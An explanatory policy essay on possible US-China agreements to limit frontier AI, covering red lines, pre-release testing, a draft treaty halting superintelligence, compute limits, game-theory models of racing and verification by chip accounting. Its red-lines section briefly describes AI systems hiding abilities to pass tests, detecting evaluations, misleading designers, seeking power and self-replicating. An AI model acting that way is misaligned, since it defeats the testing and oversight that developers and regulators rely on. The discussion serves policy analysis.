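Red lines are more demanding than research because they forbid something. The best-known list is in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on in Beijing. Governments can enforce a red line only if someone can tell when a system has crossed it, and the five on this list differ greatly in how easily a violation can be detected.

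| Red line | What no AI system should do | Could anyone detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | Copying often leaves traces in computer logs. Improvement is harder to judge, because one general approval could cover months of work |
| Power seeking | Act to "unduly increase its power and influence" | Not until the parties define "unduly" |
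| Weapons | "Substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction | Yes, by comparing people who use the model with people who do not, once the parties put a number on "substantially" |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks on its own that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Partly. Tests can measure the skill, but the parties would have to agree what loss is serious |
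| Deception | Be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about the other four | Only when the deception fails |

The Hugging Face breach in July shows how much depends on the wording. OpenAI could argue that the financial losses were not serious, but the scientists wrote about what a system is *able* to do, so a model can cross this line before it harms anyone. Claude Mythos and similar models may well have crossed it already. A government that adopted the list word for word might then have to withdraw models that companies rely on, and it would be tempted to ignore the violation instead.

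The line on deception is the hardest to enforce, because a model that successfully hides its abilities will pass the test. Some models can already detect when they are being tested.

The scientists' solution was to make developers demonstrate, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross the lines. A regulator can easily check whether a company has submitted this evidence, even if it cannot tell whether a model seeks power. The scientists also wanted countries to register the largest models and training runs, and to make access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. The proposal's weakness is that nobody can yet prove that a frontier model will never seek power, so a regulator would have to either block every such model or accept weak evidence.

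Companies would lose few sales by refusing to help people design nuclear weapons. A strict limit on AI self-improvement would cost them far more, because leading developers now use AI to build their next models. The self-improvement line would do the most to prevent loss of control, but governments will probably agree on the weapons line first.

### Common tests before release

The three parties could agree that no developer may release a frontier model until it has passed tests that all three recognise. China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, seemed open to something like this before the May summit. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, he proposed a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off".

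Common tests would reduce the risk that a developer releases a dangerous model because it tested for the danger poorly or not at all. They would also let officials in Washington, Beijing and Brussels understand each other's results. The tests would delay each release. Publishers of open-weight models would face a greater burden, since they cannot recall a model after release and might never be able to release one that fails.

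If each country tests only its own models, the others have to trust the results. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint testing may require giving outsiders privileged access to the models and the testing systems, which could compromise both. The parties could publish the tests that contain no secrets, while each government ran its own weapons-related tests and reported only the method and the result. Early experiments suggest that a secure computing environment can also run a test without revealing the test's contents.

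The parties would also have to decide what happens when a model fails a safety test. Otherwise, companies would have to measure dangers without having to act on them. Tests before release, like those under the EU's AI Act, don't cover models that developers keep for internal use, so some researchers want to set limits before training begins.

### A treaty to halt superintelligence

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles for a treaty that the United States and China would lead and nearly every other country would join. They offer the text as an illustration and its numbers as best guesses, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

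Under Article I, each country promises not to build superintelligence or permit activities that bring it materially closer. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft treats anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to measure how much computing was used, which is much easier than judging whether a model is deceptive or seeks power.

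Article III creates an Executive Council and a technical body beneath it. The United States and China would at first be the Council's only members. The Council would decide by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's actions. Europe would have no vote unless the two countries admitted it. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

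Article IV limits training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 are unrestricted. A separate limit of 10^23 applies to further training of models that existed before the treaty, because many of them are already on the internet and nobody can take them back. The technical body can exempt projects such as self-driving cars and medical tools.

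Articles V to VII deal with chips and measure computing power in H100s, Nvidia chips that many companies have used to train AI. Within 120 days, owners would have to place any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility that inspectors can visit. They would still own the chips and could keep running existing models. Officials would track every new AI chip from the factory to the data centre and halt production wherever they could not do so. If inspectors could not establish what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

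Articles VIII and IX restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, cheaper to train or trainable on scattered computers, as well as research that would improve AI chips. Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and punish those who broke them. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough that governments might be able to track the work of a large share of them. Article X adds intelligence gathering, protection for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

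Under Article XI, a country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. Article XII lets a country act against anyone trying to build superintelligence, first with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes on data centres. The other parties promise not to retaliate. Article XIII lets the technical body test permitted models and use the results to revise the limits, and Article XIV lets the Council amend the treaty. Under Article XV, a country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before it goes.

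These rules would bind smaller countries more tightly than the United States and China. A short-notice inspection needs the Council's consensus, so either country could veto one on its own soil. If either withdrew from the agreement, it would probably keep its chips. The other could then invoke Article XII, but that would mean attacking a nuclear power, and no government would rely on its rival's advance promise not to treat the attack as hostile.

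Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would forgo useful AI abilities and the United States would give up its lead in AI. Companies and financial markets would lose money, inspections might leak secrets, and an authoritarian government could abuse the monitoring. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable.

They also describe one way to reach the treaty in six stages. The first is a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The second adds secure communication channels, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs. In the third, the two governments negotiate limits and test ways to check them, and in the fourth the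 treaty takes effect. The last two are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence safely. The incident channel agreed in September belongs to the second stage, but the two governments have not yet made the cyberattack promise from the first.

### How large a model the draft would allow

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is lower than it may sound. A standard approximation for language models is:

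training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

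Meta released a model of roughly this size, Llama 3 70B, in April 2024.

| Limit | FLOP | The 70-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and monitoring under the MIRI draft | 10^22 | 630 times the limit |
| Ban under the MIRI draft | 10^24 | 6.3 times the limit |
| Sanders-Casar pause and the EU's systemic-risk presumption | 10^25 | 63% of the limit |

The draft treaty would therefore forbid a new model of a kind that was freely available in 2024, but the Sanders-Casar pause would not. To train on the same amount of text under the treaty, a developer would have to shrink the model to about 11 billion parameters.

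The same calculation shows why the draft restricts chips as well as training. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, this training run would take more than 12 years on 16 H100s but about 18 hours on 100,000.

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula has to count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues cite. The formula also leaves out later training, such as reinforcement learning, which would count under the draft.

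### Objections to a halt and to a weak deal

A fixed limit on computing gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match the 70-billion-parameter model within the 10^24 limit after about 20 months. After about six years, it would take less than 10^22 FLOP, and the developer would not have to tell anyone. A single new idea can speed this up, as the transformer did. That design, which today's language models use, brought about as much progress as two ordinary years.

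The proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP dates from the middle of 2025. If training has kept getting more efficient at the same rate, 10^24 FLOP can now produce roughly what took 4 × 10^24 then. That is about the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that startled the American industry in January 2025. According to the proposal, it would be better to limit what a model can do than how much computing its training takes, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

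The draft's remedy is to restrict the research and lower the limits when necessary. Both would help for a while. But if the limits keep falling, they will eventually cover home computers, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might pursue a new method unnoticed. The treaty therefore depends more on its research ban than on its exact limits, and the ban is the hardest part to enforce.

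Another problem is that the draft lets people keep running existing models. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought those models could do little to help build superintelligence, but they warned that once AI could automate a large part of AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Britain's AI Security Institute now believes that AI is much closer to improving itself without human involvement. Anyone negotiating the treaty today would probably have to add limits on what companies do with their best models, which are more intrusive and harder to check than limits on training.

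Critics such as Daniel Castro object that a halt would also delay benefits in medicine and science. The draft reduces the delay by keeping today's models in use and exempting specialised systems, such as those for diagnosing disease or discovering drugs. But a more capable general model might find treatments that a specialised one would miss, and some patients could not wait for them. The harm depends heavily on how long the halt lasts. Scher and colleagues think that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they are prepared for a halt of decades. Because the Council needs consensus, either the United States or China could keep the ban in force after the other had concluded that the danger was over. A halt that expired after a few years unless both renewed it would be easier to defend.

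A weak deal has the opposite fault, which is that people may think it does more than it does. This has already happened with the 2024 statement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Even Bucknall and colleagues, some of whom specialise in AI governance, describe it as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control. Bessent's account of a promise about military AI could mislead people in the same way. A legislator who believes the two leaders have dealt with a danger has less reason to pass a law against it.

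But a limited agreement can state its limits clearly. The negotiators of the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they could not detect them reliably, and the treaty's title names only the atmosphere, outer space and under water. Testing continued underground, but nobody had reason to think the treaty had stopped it. The technical exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose is also unlikely to mislead people in this way, because it contains no promise that they could overrate.

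### Treaty or executive agreement

The legal form an agreement needs in the United States depends mainly on what it would oblige the country to do. A technical exchange or a statement of red lines can be a political commitment, which needs no vote. An incident channel could be an executive agreement, which does not need the Senate's two-thirds vote. Richard Nixon's government made its 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear accidents this way.

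A president can make an executive agreement alone if the Constitution or an existing law gives him the power to carry it out. He cannot use one to override an act of Congress or to spend money that Congress has not provided. He also needs legal authority to tell private companies what to do. Export control law gives him some. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that in June 2026 the government used export controls to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and the company took its newest public model off the market. But because export controls apply to what foreigners can obtain, they would be a weak basis for forbidding an American company to train a model at home for its own use.

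The president would need Congress for that. One route is for both houses to approve the agreement by simple majority, as they did in 1972 for a five-year freeze on American and Soviet missile launchers. A 1961 law also forbids the government to accept militarily significant limits on American arms without either a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers could dispute whether a frontier model counts as arms, but it would be hard to argue that the law didn't apply to a cap covering the Pentagon's own training runs.

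The other route is a treaty, which needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote, so 34 can block it. The Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and the United States has never ratified it. Even if the Senate approves a treaty, Congress often has to pass a further law before it binds companies. Congress passed such a law for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1998, a year after the Senate approved the treaty.

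The MIRI draft would face particular trouble in the Senate, because senators would have to accept a Chinese veto over changes to the rules for American companies, and amendments that took effect without another Senate vote. Courts might also object, since the government may owe companies compensation for taking their chips, and a ban on publishing research could conflict with the right to free speech. The closest American precedent for the draft's research limits is the rule that nuclear information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. The Supreme Court has never settled whether the government can apply that rule to privately developed information.

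EU member states would probably have to sign any agreement that covered military AI, alongside the EU itself, because they remain responsible for national security.

An executive agreement is quicker, but Chinese negotiators know that Trump is due to leave office in January 2029. They have little reason to accept a lasting limit in exchange for an American promise that his successor may not keep.

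## Why each side is tempted to race, and when it would hold back

A government can want an agreement on AI and still expect to gain by breaking it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show when it would do so. Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to hold back, by keeping to an agreed limit, or to race. The table scores each outcome for both countries, with the American score first. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

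| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **The United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise does not solve it, because each country does best by breaking its promise while the other keeps it.

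Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a common version of this reasoning, in which America must slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes this by scoring a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. On that measure, a country that pauses while its rival continues always becomes less secure. But this conclusion follows almost entirely from the choice of measure, which gives no weight to accidents.

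### Playing more than once

Governments make this choice repeatedly, so a country that cheats this year may be worse off later. Let d be the weight a government gives to the next round relative to the present one, where d = 1 means equal weight. Let p be the chance that the other side detects cheating in any round. Once the other side detects cheating, both countries race permanently.

A country that cheats for one round gains 4 − 3 = 1. If it is caught, it loses 3 − 1 = 2 in every later round. All those later rounds together are worth d + d² + d³ + ..., which adds up to d/(1 − d). Holding back is at least as good as cheating when the expected loss is no smaller than the gain:

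2p × d/(1 − d) ≥ 1

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d and rearranging gives:

d(1 + 2p) ≥ 1

The same condition applies to a country that plans to keep cheating until it is caught. With d = 0.8, p must be at least 0.125, so inspectors need to catch only one cheat in eight. With d = 0.5, p must be at least 0.5. If d is below one third, even certain detection won't deter cheating.

A belief that the race will soon be won lowers d, because the threat of punishment works only if there is a later round in which to punish. If a government values next year at 0.9 of this year and is sure the contest will still be open then, a detection rate of about 6% is enough to deter it from racing. If it thinks there is a one-in-three chance that somebody will have won by then, d falls to 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, and the detection rate has to be at least 33%. The belief that superintelligence is only a few years away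 therefore makes an agreement harder to keep, although people who warn of this usually mean that an agreement is urgent.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, gives a fuller version of the repeated game. In this version, AGI arrives once, at an unknown time, and ends the game. Until then, both countries earn ordinary returns from their AI. Cooperation is easiest to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and if, in the meantime, the two countries earn more when both develop AI carefully than when both race.

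Permanent racing is a crude punishment because, in reality, a single mistaken accusation would end the agreement for good. The simple model doesn't include this risk because it has no false alarms. Negotiators would probably want a milder response to a first suspicion, but that would also deter violations less.

### When racing is dangerous

So far, the country that races alone wins safely. Now suppose that racing alone has a probability r of ending in a disaster worth −6. Its average payoff becomes:

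4(1 − r) − 6r = 4 − 10r

With the other payoffs held fixed, this falls below 3 once r exceeds 10%. A country that expects its rival to hold back then does best to hold back too. But if it expects its rival to race, racing still gives it 1 instead of 0. There are now two stable outcomes, one in which both countries hold back and one in which both race. This is an assurance problem, because each country needs good reason to believe that the other will hold back.

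In the model, how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back depends on r. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 3q on average, and racing is worth q(4 − 10r) + (1 − q). Holding back is at least as good as racing when q ≥ 1/(10r), so the required confidence falls from 80% at r = 12.5% to 50% at r = 20%.

Public statements provide little of this confidence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts that on 20 November, the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". But with r at 20%, a country that meant to race would still prefer its rival to hold back, so it would have reason to say the same thing.

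The 10% threshold depends on the score given to disaster and is not an estimate of anything. If disaster scored −96, the threshold would be 1%, and someone thinking of human extinction might choose a much lower score.

Holding the other payoffs fixed also leaves out the harm that a runaway AI could do to both countries, whoever built it. Suppose a disaster leaves each country with a payoff of −6, whichever of them raced. If the danger is the same with one country racing as with two, a country that stops while its rival continues gives up the competition and is no safer, so it should keep racing. If each racer instead adds its own independent risk r of disaster, racing against a racer has an expected payoff of 7(1 − r)² − 6, and stopping has one of −6r. Stopping is then better once r exceeds 1/7, or about 14%, even if the rival continues, as China could under the Sanders-Casar bill.

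Abraham and colleagues assume that one racer creates the whole danger and a second adds nothing. In their single-round game, the choice depends on whether

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

A is the value of reaching AGI first, B is the value of coming second, and c is the harm from the danger. A careful country's chance of coming first against a rival that races is x. If x is 30%, racing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. If A is also 10 more than B, racing gains the country 2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2 and an assurance game if it is above 2.

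Katzke and Futerman (2024) think superintelligence belongs in the second group. They argue that the usual reason for racing, that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, is also a reason not to race, because it would make war and loss of control more likely. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, likewise finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

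### What the simple game leaves out

The two countries are not equally placed, because American companies are ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a gap between leader and follower and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers. It then calculates how bad a catastrophe must be, compared with the value of a safe win, before a country prefers to pause. The thresholds below come from its formulas and assume that the winner takes everything and that there is little doubt about what is needed to win.

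| Country's position | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | Catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a win is good | 8.9 times |
| Leader, with a 90% chance of winning | Always | 1.0 times |
| Follower, with a 10% chance of winning | 3.7 times | 16.8 times |

The leader can pause most easily, while the follower is tempted to cut corners on safety to catch up. If that is right, Washington could hold back more easily than Beijing, but would also have more reason to worry about the other side cheating. In this model, though, a "pause" means developing AI with maximum safety, and one of the countries still wins in the end, so the thresholds are of little help in judging a permanent ban. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and choosing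 the formulas' inputs takes a lot of judgement.

The simple game also leaves out companies. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which participants who follow safety procedures use more resources and move more slowly than those who skip them. Competing companies have the same incentive to skip them. Their government can change that incentive by imposing the same rules on all of them, but no authority can do that to the United States and China. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that in role-playing exercises, races could start between companies alone, especially when governments let them act freely and ignored the risks. When players portrayed American and Chinese leaders more realistically, the races often led to last-minute negotiations between the two states, which usually failed under the time pressure.

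Adding more countries would probably make restraint harder, as Roussel and colleagues expect, because each would have to trust all the others. Europe is currently too far behind to compete much, so this difficulty matters more for a lasting agreement than for a first one.

Governments may also disagree about r. Suppose one puts it at 2% and the other at 20%. For the first, racing alone is worth 3.8, so it races whatever the other does. The second would hold back if it trusted its rival to do the same, but it expects the first to race, so it races too. One government's low estimate of r is therefore enough to make both race. Trump dismisses fears of extinction, while *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but did not call for a slowdown.

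### The case for keeping an American lead

Scott Bessent's view, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment summarised it for Thompson, is that if China reached superintelligence first, it could destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient. In the game, this means holding back alone is worth far less than 0. If it is as bad as the disaster (−6) and r is 20%, a government needs to be 87.5% confident that its rival will hold back, instead of 50%, before holding back itself. Few American officials have that much confidence in Beijing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor in May that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner" and said talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

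Sheehan accepts that the prisoner's dilemma is real but doubts that superintelligence would bring such a decisive advantage. He says that nuclear specialists find the idea hard to accept. A country with hidden submarines and mobile missiles does not become defenceless because its rival has better AI. But nobody has experience of a superintelligence, and a government may not want to stake its survival on the specialists being right.

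A different argument is that a lead gives a country time for safety work. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to stay well ahead so that it could use part of its lead for extra safety work when necessary, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The thresholds from Roussel and colleagues partly support this, because a leader can pause in circumstances where evenly matched countries would keep racing.

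Most of the experts consulted for *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) put China about half a year behind the US at the frontier, though nobody can measure the gap reliably. Washington could therefore devote about half a year at most to safety before China drew level, and Scher and colleagues thought even five years might be too short. A lead also helps only if the leader is willing to use it up, and a government that has promised to win will find it hard to explain why it is letting its rival catch up.

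Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that Aschenbrenner's plan needs China to stand by while the United States builds superintelligence and then accept American terms. They also point out that an American monopoly on the technology could help a would-be dictator in the United States.

The three risks in Rendall and colleagues' title are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. Only one country can win the race, and it might not be the United States. A war could start because AI, unlike missiles, is hard to count, so each side could misjudge the other's strength. A government that believed its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage might risk an attack. Because so many advanced chips come from Taiwan, a race would also make a crisis there more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues admit, though, that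 political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make a preventive war less likely. They consider loss of control the worst of the three risks because it could endanger everyone, including the winner.

They recommend that the two countries research AI safety, both separately and together, and share the results. No country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even an American government that distrusts China has a reason to publish a safety method that works. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories already expect to build on American safety work. But sharing this research would not remove the temptation to race. If better methods cut r from 20% to 5%, the world would be safer, but the value of racing alone would rise from 2 to 3.5, above the 3 for holding back, and the prisoner's dilemma would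 return.

### Whether the race is a self-fulfilling story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge rejects the premise that two countries are racing. In his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, he points out that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. He argues that almost all the talk of a race for global dominance comes from the West, and that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

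Those companies benefit from the story, so they have a motive to exaggerate it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes them promoting it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, used the danger of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation. The companies' motive doesn't show that they are wrong about China, and officials who had nothing to sell shared the worry. Joe Biden's senior advisers privately told reporters that they judged every move on AI by whether it would keep China from getting there first.

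The story does little damage in the prisoner's dilemma, where a country races whatever it believes about its rival. It does more when racing is dangerous enough to make assurance the problem, because a country's choice then depends on that belief. With r at 20%, an American government that is 60% confident in Chinese restraint should hold back, and one that is 40% confident should race. If the United States raced, China would have good reason to join in, which would seem to confirm the original fear. Essays from Cambridge's AI & Geopolitics Project make a similar point about talk of an arms race, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

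### Is Beijing racing for superintelligence?

The government's priorities are the best evidence that China is not racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, notes in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* that the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which sets targets for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke found no sign of a state programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. The leadership also has pressing uses for ordinary AI, since China's population is shrinking and youth unemployment is 19%.

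Spending plans support the same conclusion. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Alibaba, whose chief executive Eddie Wu is one of the few Chinese business leaders to talk openly about superintelligence, announced a plan worth about $53 billion.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues the opposite. It traces official interest in AGI through a state-backed institute founded in Beijing in 2020, a municipal plan in 2023 and a Shanghai research programme in 2025. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The foundation argues that Beijing treats wide use and frontier research as two parts of one strategy, so evidence that it promotes wide use is not evidence against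 its interest in frontier research. That is a fair point, but Xi's words would suit almost any industrial policy, and the foundation calls his remarks only a "tacit endorsement" of AGI.

Part of the disagreement comes from the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can also mean general-purpose AI, a category that includes ordinary chatbots. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, accepts that reading for documents from 2017 but not for the five-year plan of March 2026, in which Beijing lists AGI separately from general-purpose models and tells researchers to "explore pathways" towards it. "Explore" is a weak verb in a plan full of firm targets, and the plan's summary omits AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious", meaning interested but not convinced that AGI is close or would decide everything.

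Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. A leaked transcript of an investor meeting in May 2026 shows that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building AGI. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". MiniMax, which other Chinese companies see as purely commercial, said in February that AI was generating 80% of its new code. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) describes Chinese developers trying to catch up with Anthropic in self-improving AI. Qian thinks the companies would automate their own research whether or not they believed in AGI, because it makes them more productive. Many Chinese scientists expect human-level AI to need robots that learn from the physical world, which would take longer than improving software alone.

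Some Chinese commentators also describe AI development as a race. Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’ China cannot afford to lose*, reports a Chinese academic's warning that falling behind could weaken the country's power and even shift the balance over Taiwan. This makes it harder to argue that only the West sees a race, though one academic doesn't speak for China's leaders.

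The evidence suggests that Beijing wants AI mainly for economic growth and control at home, and that Chinese companies would like to reach AGI and could change direction quickly if the government told them to. China's shortage of advanced chips makes its intentions harder to read, because a country that has chosen not to race would behave much like one that lacks the chips to do so. If Beijing gained access to many more chips, concentrating them in a few laboratories for very large training runs would be strong evidence of a race, while spreading them among factories, hospitals and local governments would be evidence against one.

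## How compliance could be checked

Neither the United States nor China is likely to keep to a limit for long unless it would probably notice the other breaking it. In the simple repeated game, catching one violation in eight was sometimes enough. Even that could be difficult, because the violation would happen inside a computer and the violators might work for the government that signed the agreement.

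### Why inspectors would count chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, in buildings with heavy-duty power and cooling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the owners of large clusters declare their chips and what they use them for, and that inspectors check the declarations. The paper also considers tracking electricity, code and data. Electricity has too many other uses, and code and data take up too little space to find, since a better algorithm may fill only a few pages and the training data fits on a shelf of disks.

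Few companies can make the chips. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites data from the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace many of the others, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

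### What a thousand chips can do in a month

Take a data centre with 1,000 Nvidia H100s. During training, each might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly 40% of its top speed in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers often use. In 30 days of 86,400 seconds, the site performs:

1,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP

That figure is just over the MIRI draft's limit and about a tenth of the Sanders-Casar threshold. An inspector who did not know the chips' utilization rate would have to estimate it from external evidence.

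| Measurement | What the inspector learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | The site can perform at most about 10^18 FLOP per second | Whether the chips were running |
| 30 days of operation | The total is at most about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | How hard the chips worked |
| A steady 1 MW, or 720 MWh over the month | The chips were busy almost all the time | What they were computing |

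The power figure follows from Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW. An inspector cannot calculate the exact number of operations from power use, because different kinds of work use different amounts of power.

An inspector couldn't tell from any of these measurements whether the chips were training a model or serving users. With 10^24 FLOP, a company could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 2.4 trillion tokens or run 7.1 trillion tokens through a finished model of the same size, because training takes about three times as many operations per token. The inspector also wouldn't know what data the company had used, whether it was continuing a run that began elsewhere, or whether the resulting model was dangerous.

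Baker and colleagues propose "compute accounting". The operator declares every large job, and inspectors check a sample. They then add up the chip-hours to see whether enough are unaccounted for to allow a violation. The same percentage error hides more computation at a larger site. At a site with 1,000 chips, a 1% error could hide about 10^22 FLOP a month. With 100,000 chips, it could hide 10^24, enough for a whole run at the draft treaty's limit. The largest data centres therefore need the most exact accounts, although they are the easiest to find.

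### Six layers of checking

Inspectors would have to establish that an operator's declarations are true, that the declared work follows the rules, that known data centres are doing no large-scale undeclared work, and that no large data centre is hidden. Anyone trying to cheat would exploit whichever of these the inspectors check least well. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks, each of which could eventually cover all four.

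| Layer | What inspectors measure | Who sees the data | How a cheat could defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code, data and models that a chip used | Software that both sides have approved; inspectors get the results | Exploit a flaw in the chip or plant one during manufacture | Basic versions are on sale, but probably not secure against a government |
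| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Computers that both sides trust | Send data by routes the taps miss | Pilots; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power, temperature or electromagnetic signals | Computers that both sides trust | Stay within the margin of error or fake the records of declared work | Experiments on single chips |
| Whistleblowers | What employees know about violations | Inspectors, in confidence | Use a small and loyal team | Could start soon |
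| Interviews | Whether employees' accounts are consistent | Inspectors, who keep to agreed subjects | Rehearse a false story | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Communications, computer systems and human sources | The agency that collects it | Use strong counterintelligence | Already in use |

The chip itself could provide the most detail. A feature called secure boot restricts the chip to approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of its work. Another feature, confidential computing, lets a tester run an agreed test on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic.

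A government suspected of cheating owns the chips being checked and may control the factory that made them. Security features have also failed against attackers with far fewer resources than a government. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. Engineers often cannot repair such a flaw once the chip has been made, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

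Taps and sensors avoid part of this problem because inspectors can choose a supplier they trust and add the devices to chips already in use. Sensors can't show that a declaration is true, so inspectors would also rerun random pieces of the declared training and check whether the results roughly matched. Keeping the margin of error small might require a device on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions.

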